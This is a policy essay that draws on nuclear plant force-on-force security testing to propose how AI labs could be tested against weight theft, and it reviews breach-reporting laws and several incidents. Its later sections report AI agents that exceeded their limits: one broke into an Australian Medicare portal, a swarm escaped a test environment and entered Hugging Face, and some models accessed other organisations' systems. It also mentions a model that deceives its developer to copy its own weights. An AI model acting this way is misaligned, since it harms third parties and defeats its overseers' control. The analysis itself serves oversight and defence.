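Each plant must be able to defeat the attackers in the NRC's design basis threat, an official description of their abilities, equipment and tactics. The public outline includes vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and an armed assault, possibly with an insider's help. In 2007 the NRC added attacks by several teams from several entry points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. Two factories that handle highly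 enriched uranium must also defend against its theft.

A 2005 law requires the NRC to test each plant at least once every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure used in 2025, and a background paper by NRC staff adds the timetable:

1. **Notice.** The NRC tells the plant's owner in advance, partly so that the owner can arrange two sets of guards. One takes part in the exercise while the other protects the plant.
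2. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the site and play out attacks on a model of it. With advice from US special forces, they write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.
3. **Two-week interval.** The mock attackers rehearse. The owner sees the attack plans in order to prepare the simulations, and can object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat.
4. **Exercise week.** The attackers, using laser equipment and blank ammunition, try to "destroy" a target set. This is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. There are normally two exercises.

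The NRC scores an exercise as effective if the guards protect the target set and ineffective if the attackers destroy all of it. The result is marginal if the attackers destroy part of the set before the guards stop them, and indeterminate if something artificial distorts the exercise too much to judge.

When inspectors find a deficiency, they stay on site until the plant has temporary protection in place (NRC, 2013). They then review the owner's plan for a permanent repair.

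Failing an exercise has otherwise had few consequences for owners. The NRC rates findings from green (very low significance) to red (high significance), and it rated every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 green. A green finding needs no further action from the NRC once the owner has fixed the problem. This leniency suits a test meant to find weaknesses, but "very low significance" poorly describes a simulated meltdown.

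### Failure rates

In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory, and cancelled three others because of bad weather or a government shutdown. Thirty were effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The table compares these results with earlier ones. The oldest results come from Lyman (2026), *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, and the 2014 results come from the trade magazine POWER.

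| Period | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants (47%) |
| 2014 | 23 exercises | 1 exercise |
| 2018 to 2024 | Normally two exercises at each plant inspected | 6 exercises, never more than 2 in a year |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 2 exercises (6%) |

If the NRC inspected about 17 plants a year from 2018 to 2025, roughly 6% of inspections included a failure. That is near the low end of Lyman's estimate that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. Much of the improvement since the 1990s is probably real, because the NRC made both the design basis threat and the mock attackers tougher after 2001.

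NRC staff wrote that the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans, even at plants that have already been tested several times. This is some of the best evidence that a regulator should stage mock attacks on a facility as well as audit it.

### How the tests lost credibility, and the repairs

Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts that the industry responded to the early failures by pressing the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it in summer 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the testing team, objected internally, and the dispute reached the press. The NRC reinstated the tests but was about to let plants run their own when the September 2001 attacks made that politically impossible.

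Nearly half of the plants failed the early tests, even though the tests were too easy. GAO reported in 2003 that plants used more guards during an exercise than on a normal day, and that the mock attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics.

The NRC relaunched the programme in 2004 with better-trained attackers, but the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so a mock attacker who did well could embarrass his own employer and perhaps lose it a contract. GAO told Congress that year that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. The Energy Department's inspector general had already found that Wackenhut guards at Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, saw simulations of the attacks before a test in 2003.

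The 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes the main remedies. The NRC sets training standards for the mock attackers and requires a clear separation between them and the plant's guards. Military advisers independently judge the attackers' performance. These measures reduced the conflict but did not end it, because the Nuclear Energy Institute still manages one of the two attack teams and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other.

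GAO found a different problem in 2006. After NRC staff drafted a tougher design basis threat, the industry objected to parts of it and the NRC removed some of them. GAO said this created the appearance that the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, instead of on the terrorist threat. A company that can influence the threat description can make the exercise easier to pass without cheating.

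### Handing the tests to the plants

In May 2024 the NRC's commissioners agreed that the agency would lead one exercise instead of two at each plant in every three-year cycle, and would observe a second one run by the plant. The change took effect in January 2026. By then President Trump had ordered the agency to reduce regulatory burdens, and the industry was asking for much more.

In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute called for an end to NRC-led exercises. It argued that they duplicate plants' own regular drills and temporarily double the need for guards, and that independent attackers and NRC observers would keep the tests rigorous. It also proposed a narrower design basis threat, with shorter attacks, credit for the arrival of the police and no "omniscient insider".

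The NRC's staff proposed a compromise in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC would still lead two exercises and choose the targets, but owners could write the scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. An ineffective exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself, and the NRC would stop using the terms "effective" and "ineffective". The staff estimated that each inspection would take 144 to 208 hours of inspectors' time, down from 393.

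The staff also planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many of the attackers' capabilities a scenario can combine. Inspectors would stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through certain narrow openings. The staff acknowledged that people might conclude the exercises no longer tested the full design basis threat.

The commissioners approved most of this in April 2026 but went further. *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps NRC-led exercises at one per inspection until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant conducts. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered this option.

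Supporters have some reasonable arguments. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that owners know their plants better than the agency does, and that scores had encouraged both sides to try to win instead of learn. Simulated gunfights do produce disputed results. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the wider overhaul keeps the goals of security inspection at about half the cost.

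The stronger evidence is against the change. The NRC staff's background paper names three safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standardised equipment, and scenarios developed by the NRC. It adds that none of them applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. Unless the agency replaces them before 2028, it will depend on the kind of self-testing that Orrik opposed. The reports to Congress will also no longer include the yearly count of failures, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether security has declined.

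Lyman calls the industry's request "legally dubious". The 2005 law requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include these exercises, which seems to mean more than watching them. But the law lets the Commission decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary, so a court could rule for either side.

The NRC proposed another set of changes in June 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. Lyman objects that the new definition of sabotage would exclude a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 if the projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

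### What would carry over to AI labs

A regulator could copy much of the original programme. Labs would know which attackers they had to stop, examiners would choose the targets, and a lab could not put off a test indefinitely. The NRC's practice of staying until temporary protection is in place would be especially useful, given that the federal agency CISA tested left a reported flaw open for over two weeks.

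The Wackenhut case also suggests that no company should run mock attacks on a lab it helps to defend. Many security firms sell both attack testing and defence. The examiners should also limit who at the lab sees the attack plan, since even an honest control group can reveal details by accident.

The idea of a target set also applies well to AI labs, where it could be the smallest combination of things that gives a thief a usable model, such as an encrypted copy of the weights and the key to decrypt it. If a red team obtained the weights but not the key, the result would be marginal, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

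A nuclear plant has a fence, a limited number of targets and guards who can hear shooting, and an assault may be over in minutes. But attackers can reach an AI lab through remote logins, software suppliers, cloud companies or employees, and may stay for months unnoticed. Most of the difficulty is in detecting them, and a short, announced exercise barely tests detection. Examiners could save time by giving the red team an ordinary employee's account at the start, but they would then need a separate test of how well the lab keeps intruders out.

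The uranium factories are a closer comparison because a thief there has to get the uranium out. But copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the kind of inventory check that reveals missing uranium would not detect the theft.

The NRC checks plants' cybersecurity mainly through inspections, which produced 41 of its 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The agency expected fewer findings as the plants' programmes matured, and in April 2026 it reduced these inspections from every two years to every three. An AI lab's systems change far too quickly for a three-year cycle.

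### A design basis threat for a lab

RAND's classes of attackers are a useful start. They describe budgets and skills, but not everything an examiner needs to know to plan a test. The entries below are illustrative.

| What the description must state | Possible entry for a lab |
|---|---|
| Attackers' resources | 100 specialists, one year and $10 million, as in RAND's standard state operation |
| Goals | Copy the weights, plant a backdoor or steal research secrets |
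| Insiders | One engineer with access to the weights, and one employee of the cloud company |
| Prior knowledge | Everything a former employee could remember about the network and staff |
| Ways in | Remote access, suppliers, the cloud company, employees' devices and the buildings |
| Tools | Three previously unknown software flaws, and AI models as good as any on public sale |
| Time inside | Up to six months |
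| Outside help for the lab | The cloud company responds within an hour; no warning from the government |
| What counts as defeat | The attackers obtain a complete target set or alter a model unnoticed |
| Next revision | Within six months |

Labs would probably dispute the row on insiders most, as the nuclear industry has. An attacker helped by two engineers is much harder to stop than an attacker helped by one, because two engineers could approve each other's access to the weights. The row on tools would need to be revised most often, because a description written before the latest AI models could leave out attacks that have since become easy.

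The nuclear precedent helps least with state attackers. A separate NRC rule excuses plant owners from defending against foreign enemies of the United States, which is considered the government's job. A lab regulator could not simply copy this exemption, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights and no army protects labs' servers from them. But if the regulator required labs to defeat such attackers immediately, every lab would presumably fail, since Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

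One solution would be for the regulator to publish two threat descriptions. Labs would have to be able to defeat the first, covering criminals and ordinary insiders, immediately, and the second, covering state attackers, by a fixed date. Before that date, examiners could test labs against the second threat without penalising failure. If a lab missed the deadline, the regulator could restrict which models it may develop. The regulator should base the second description on intelligence about what states can do, because basing it on negotiations over what labs can afford would repeat the mistake GAO warned about in 2006.

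## Breach reports and the intrusions nobody detects

Real attackers also test a lab's defences, without notice or rules of engagement. A regulator learns how the defences performed only if somebody detects the attack and reports it. Several laws now require labs to report some security incidents, but the state laws mostly don't cover the theft of model weights.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Is theft of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? |
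|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly identical list | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers | No |
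| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incident" | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably, under the code |
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No fixed sum; the SEC can bring a case | Only if it matters to investors |
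| Federal critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA), not yet in force | Qualifying cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | Possibly |

The reporting duty in SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A lab that discovered that a foreign agency had copied its best model would have nothing to report under that heading. If someone used the copy two years later in an attack that injured or killed people, the duty would arise only then, and the lab would have to learn that its stolen model had played a part.

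The law's other provisions do not close the gap. The 24-hour deadline for an imminent risk of death applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Another category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that tricked its developer and copied out its own weights could therefore be reportable before anyone was hurt, while the same theft by a spy would not be. The whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes loss of property, but only to determine which employees the law protects.

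New York nearly adopted a broader rule. Under the bill that its legislature passed in 2025, as National Law Review summarised it, theft of weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it aligned some key definitions with California's. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same injury condition as SB 53, so New York will get reports on about the same narrow set of events, though it will get them sooner. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start once a lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the lab can't gain time by putting off a formal decision.

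The EU's position is more favourable but less certain. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds deadlines. It lists the exfiltration of model weights among the breaches that developers must report within five days, and does not mention injury. Its glossary defines exfiltration broadly enough to include an unauthorised person merely accessing the weights.

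A lab could still dispute this, because the five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a model "led to" the breach, wording that suits an escaped model better than a stolen one. The Act's definitions also prevail where they conflict with the code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters presumably listed weight theft because they wanted it reported, so a lab that signed the code should report it. A lab that did not sign could try to rely on the Act's narrower definition. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to settle the question.

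The securities rule requires listed companies to disclose material incidents, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important, whether or not they injure anyone or endanger the public. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* notes that the US Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security grounds. The theft of a model might be material for a company that sells little else but not for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from advertising. The rule does not apply to unlisted labs, and it may be rescinded or narrowed. Free Writings reported that five financial trade associations asked the SEC to do so in April 2026. In their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they also objected to a companion rule that makes companies describe how they manage cyber risk, partly because it requires them to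 disclose operational details.

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, could do the most to close the gap in the United States, but CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finalise the rule that puts it into effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. It will extend that duty to certain organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains. The list includes information technology but has no separate AI sector. CISA's 2024 draft covered most large companies in these sectors and required them to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, which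 would seem to include the theft of model weights. Many commenters asked for a narrower rule, so the final version may differ.

### What the first reports show

The public has learned nothing from the state reports so far. California exempts them from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's is due a year later. Even then, the count of incidents could be zero if weights had been stolen several times, as long as nobody was known to have been hurt.

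Regulators may also learn little from the reports. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. They do not ask for the details that reveal most about a lab's effort, such as how an intruder got in and who noticed. The EU code, by contrast, calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

Filings under the securities rule are public, and Microsoft made one of the first in January 2024. A Russian state group had guessed the password of an old test account in late November 2023, then read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January and disclosed it a week later. In March, Microsoft amended the filing to add that the group was using what it had found to enter, or try to enter, source code repositories and internal systems.

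An early report is therefore likely to be incomplete, so updates are essential. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York allow labs to amend their reports but don't require it.

### From intrusion to report

An intrusion leads to a report only if the lab detects it, recognises it as serious, judges that it meets the legal trigger and sends the report. Suppose that a lab suffers 10 intrusions a year. It detects 40% of them, recognises 80% of those as serious, and judges that 70% of the serious ones meet the trigger. If it reports every one of these, the regulator receives about two reports:

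10 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 2.2

These rates are invented, but they show how misleading a count of reports can be.

| Lab | Intrusions a year | Detected | Recognised as serious | Judged to meet the trigger | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 40% | 80% | 70% | 2.2 |
| Better detection | 10 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 4.5 |
| More intrusions, worse detection | 20 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 2.2 |
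| Original example, but the trigger requires injury | 10 | 40% | 80% | 2% | 0.06 |

The lab with better detection and the lab with twice as many intrusions both look twice as bad as the original, although the one with better detection is probably safer than the original. If only 2% of serious intrusions lead to a known injury, a rule that requires reports only in those cases would produce one report every 16 years. A year without reports is also weak evidence of security, since at the original rates a lab with three intrusions has a 47% chance of reporting none of them.

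Laube and Böhme's formula, D ÷ (D + S), gives the share of hidden breaches a regulator must uncover to make reporting worthwhile for a lab, where *D* is the cost of disclosure and *S* is the sanction for failing to report. New York's law caps the sanction at $1 million for a first violation. If disclosure would cost a lab $10 million in lost business and legal fees, the regulator would have to uncover 91% of hidden breaches. If confidentiality cut that cost to $100,000, 9% would be enough. The states' decision to keep reports out of public records therefore makes sense, even though it leaves outsiders with little evidence to examine.

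Improving the later steps cannot lead a lab to report intrusions it never detected. In the original example, a lab that recognised and reported everything it detected would still report only four of its ten intrusions.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on detection, based on the breaches it investigates for clients. According to its *M-Trends 2025*, the median dwell time, meaning the time from intrusion to detection, was 11 days in 2024, down from 416 in 2011. In 57% of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from outsiders. That figure includes the 14% of cases in which the attackers told the victim, usually through a ransom note.

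The median time to detect an intrusion has fallen since 2011, partly because detection has improved, but also because ransomware has become more common and ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment. Someone stealing weights has no reason to do that. When an outsider other than the attacker reported the intrusion, the median was 26 days.

Dwell-time figures also omit intruders who haven't been found. Suppose ten intruders enter ten companies. Six are found after 3, 5, 9, 13, 20 and 60 days, which gives a median of 11 days. The other four have been inside for over a year. The median for all ten is 40 days, but investigators couldn't calculate it because they don't know about those four. If the undetected intruders are the most skilled, as seems likely, the published figure mainly describes less skilled attackers, who should worry a lab least.

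State attackers who get caught have often gone unnoticed for much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), by Google's researchers, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese spies against American law firms, software companies and others. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, largely by hiding in network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. In many cases they had stayed longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could not tell how they had got in.

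An intruder with 393 days could copy a terabyte of weights more than thirty times, even through a connection capped at one megabyte per second. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps only if the lab uses the extra time to look for intruders.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how detection can fail at thousands of organisations at once. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company's network by September 2019 and possibly by January 2019. They first tested whether they could alter Orion's code unnoticed. They then added a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly signed and sent out in updates from March 2020.

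Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks before doing anything, disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic and shut down if it found certain security tools. The spies used it selectively, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they had exploited.

Several organisations saw part of the SolarWinds attack months before anybody understood it. In *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023), the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the US Justice Department noticed a server running a trial version of SolarWinds' Orion software contacting an unfamiliar address in May 2020. Investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers found no flaw in their code. That summer, the security company Volexity traced an intrusion at an American think tank to an Orion server but couldn't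 work out how the attackers had used it. Neither the department nor Volexity recognised the significance of what it had found, so neither could send an adequate report.

The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in late 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, called the employee, and learned that the phone was not his. They traced the intrusion to Orion and found the backdoor by taking apart the program's code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, and SolarWinds informed its investors two days later. The SEC later sued SolarWinds over its statements about its security, but the final notification was fast. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference during the fifteen months or more before FireEye's discovery.

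### The stolen Microsoft key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is more like a theft of weights, because the key was also a small secret that a thief could copy without removing the original. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a digital token signed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens and read other people's email without their passwords.

The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, investigated the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. A hacking group linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired in March 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a large outage, and it had no automatic alert for old ones. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software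 let the hackers use it to access business and government accounts too.

From May 2023 the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft did not detect any of this. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. It caught the intrusion because its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule worked only because the department paid extra for a more detailed log, which many other customers did not have.

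The board found the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how or when the group had taken the key. Microsoft had said publicly in September 2023 that the key had probably ended up in a file saved after a software crash. It later told the board that it had never found such a file containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. A regulator that relied on the first explanation would have been misled for six months.

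The key theft came to light because the thieves used the key to get into other people's mailboxes, and one owner noticed. A state that stole model weights could run them on its own computers, where the lab's customers would never see them, so that theft would probably be harder to discover.

The board's review also shows what follow-up can add to a breach report. Its members could not compel evidence and relied on Microsoft's cooperation, yet they documented failures missing from Microsoft's own announcements. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

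### Do disclosure laws improve security?

Most of the research concerns laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states before and after adoption. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that adopting one reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Part of that reduction may come from consumers who cancelled their cards after a warning, rather than from better security, and a lab can't cancel a stolen model in the same way.

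In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked at security work directly by checking how up to date companies' web server software was. Disclosure laws led companies to run only slightly newer software. Server software is just one part of security, and outsiders can easily see it.

Companies also seem to withhold news of the worst attacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. Investors' reaction to the concealment may explain some of the larger fall. The study also missed attacks that companies hid successfully, and it predates the SEC's current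 rule.

This evidence suggests that a reporting duty alone would improve labs' security only slightly. The duty is still worth having, because warnings help other labs look for the same attacker. Mitch and colleagues included incident reporting in all three of the compliance regimes they designed for AI developers, including the one run by industry.

### Getting more out of reporting

The most direct improvement would be to drop the injury condition and require labs to report any unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model. Detecting more intrusions requires other duties.

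The first requirement is logs, because nobody can investigate activity that a system didn't record. After SolarWinds, the White House told federal agencies to keep most logs readily searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. Logs kept that long would have covered the whole of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. But GAO reported in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for meeting the logging requirements, so somebody has to check that such requirements are met. A lab should also store logs where an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can't delete them.

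A regulator could require labs to hunt for intruders, which means searching systems on the assumption that someone is already inside, without waiting for an alarm. If the hunters find nothing, the lab should report that too. The value of that report depends on how likely the hunters were to find an intruder. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder is present. If the hunters would find one 60% of the time, an empty result reduces that chance to 15%. If they would find one only 5% of the time, the chance is still 29%. The report should therefore state which systems the hunters searched, how far back the logs went and what was missing. Staged intrusions can help estimate how good the hunters are, although a state attacker will be harder to find than most red teams.

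Near misses are more common than thefts, so they would give regulators more to learn from. In a near miss, an intruder might reach the server that controls access to the weights but get no further. The EU code asks for data on near misses only when they may be connected to a serious incident. American aviation goes further by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

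This kind of leniency could help with labs too. CIRCIA already bars governments from penalising a company solely on the basis of a report it sent to CISA. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Fines on detected breaches discourage labs from looking for them, and a smaller fine for prompt reporting would also counter this. Suppose the fine for a breach is $100 million, and outsiders reveal one breach in five. Hiding a breach, or never looking for it, then costs a lab $20 million on average, while reporting it without a discount costs the full $100 million. If prompt reporting reduces the fine to $10 million, finding and reporting the breach is cheaper. The fine should not fall to zero, because the lab would then have less reason to keep intruders out.

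## The 2023 OpenAI breach and what insiders can reveal

A lab can also discover an intrusion and tell nobody outside the company. OpenAI did this in 2023, and the public found out only because people with inside knowledge spoke to a newspaper.

### What the intruder reached

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to the New York Times, and The Star reprinted the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The two people said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, so the hacker apparently had no access to the model weights.

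OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and, according to Reuters, also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or the police. They saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no links to any foreign state.

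The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI made this judgement without help from law enforcement, and a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government. If OpenAI was right, the hacker belonged to one of the two weakest classes of attacker on RAND's scale. That would be reassuring about who had the secrets, but it would also mean that such a weak attacker had got past OpenAI's security.

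The Times published its story in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. That week, Fortune (2024) reported that an engineer had found ChatGPT's Mac app storing users' conversations unencrypted. Anyone with the app could confirm that flaw, but only insiders could reveal the theft from the forum.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing weights or research secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members, who pressed managers about security. He said he then received a formal warning for going to the board.

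OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, by his account for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the security memo. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

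The public cannot settle this dispute because neither side has published the memo or the dismissal records. A regulator interested in security would need to see the memo, which Aschenbrenner wrote before he lost his job, and the board's response to it, but would not need to settle the dispute.

### What silence saved and what it risked

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the theft. State breach laws, including California's, mainly protected personal information. The securities rule on cyber incidents took effect only in December 2023 and does not cover unlisted companies. CISA had not yet written the rule needed to put CIRCIA into effect.

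By keeping quiet about the breach, OpenAI avoided bad publicity when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Sam Altman also avoided awkward questions when he testified to the Senate about regulating AI in May 2023, because the senators had not heard of the breach. But OpenAI's silence left other labs with no warning to look for the same hacker.

The main risk for OpenAI was that the story would come out later and look worse. Laube and Böhme's formula gives a rough idea of when that risk would justify disclosure. If the chance of exposure was 30% and there was no legal sanction, silence would do less expected damage unless the extra damage from exposure was at least 2.3 times the damage from prompt disclosure. Three months after the Times story, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The exposure clearly did not ruin the company, though nobody knows how much it would have raised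 otherwise.

The same theft would probably not be reportable under state law today. California and New York require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft causes an injury, and this hacker took no weights. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* says the final version of SB 53 dropped a requirement to report code theft that causes no physical harm. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it does not mention research secrets. The EU code might cover a theft like this as a serious cybersecurity breach, though a lab could dispute that. CISA's unfinished rule might also cover it.

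### Later disclosures

Two cases from 2026 show different reasons for delay.

| Case | When it began | When the lab knew | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Two insiders told the New York Times; published July 2024 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About two weeks later, from a tip | Bloomberg's report of 21 April 2026 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the government then told the public |

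Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on documents and one person, who feared reprisal. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of the members worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where the model was located. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

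A week after Bloomberg's story, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). For details of the incident it cited press reports and Anthropic's own assurances, so the state may have known little more than the public did. SB 53 probably required no report, since the group used the model without copying its weights and nobody is known to have been hurt. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that China must already have had access. That is a guess, but the case shows that a lab's security can depend on a contractor's staff.

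In the Medicare case, OpenAI was responsible for the intruder, an internal agent running without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

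OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, in a review of billions of past agent runs. It then took at least another 29 days to email the agency, almost twice the 15 days that California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, but the government lost time too. A duty to report breaches should therefore name a recipient who is on call.

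Disclosure by one lab can also help another find its own problems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, which it might not have done without OpenAI's disclosure. It found six runs, in three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

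### Whom California's law protects

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law builds on an older California law, which bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large lab to break its own published safety framework or make materially false statements about following it, so any employee can now report either violation to the authorities with some protection.

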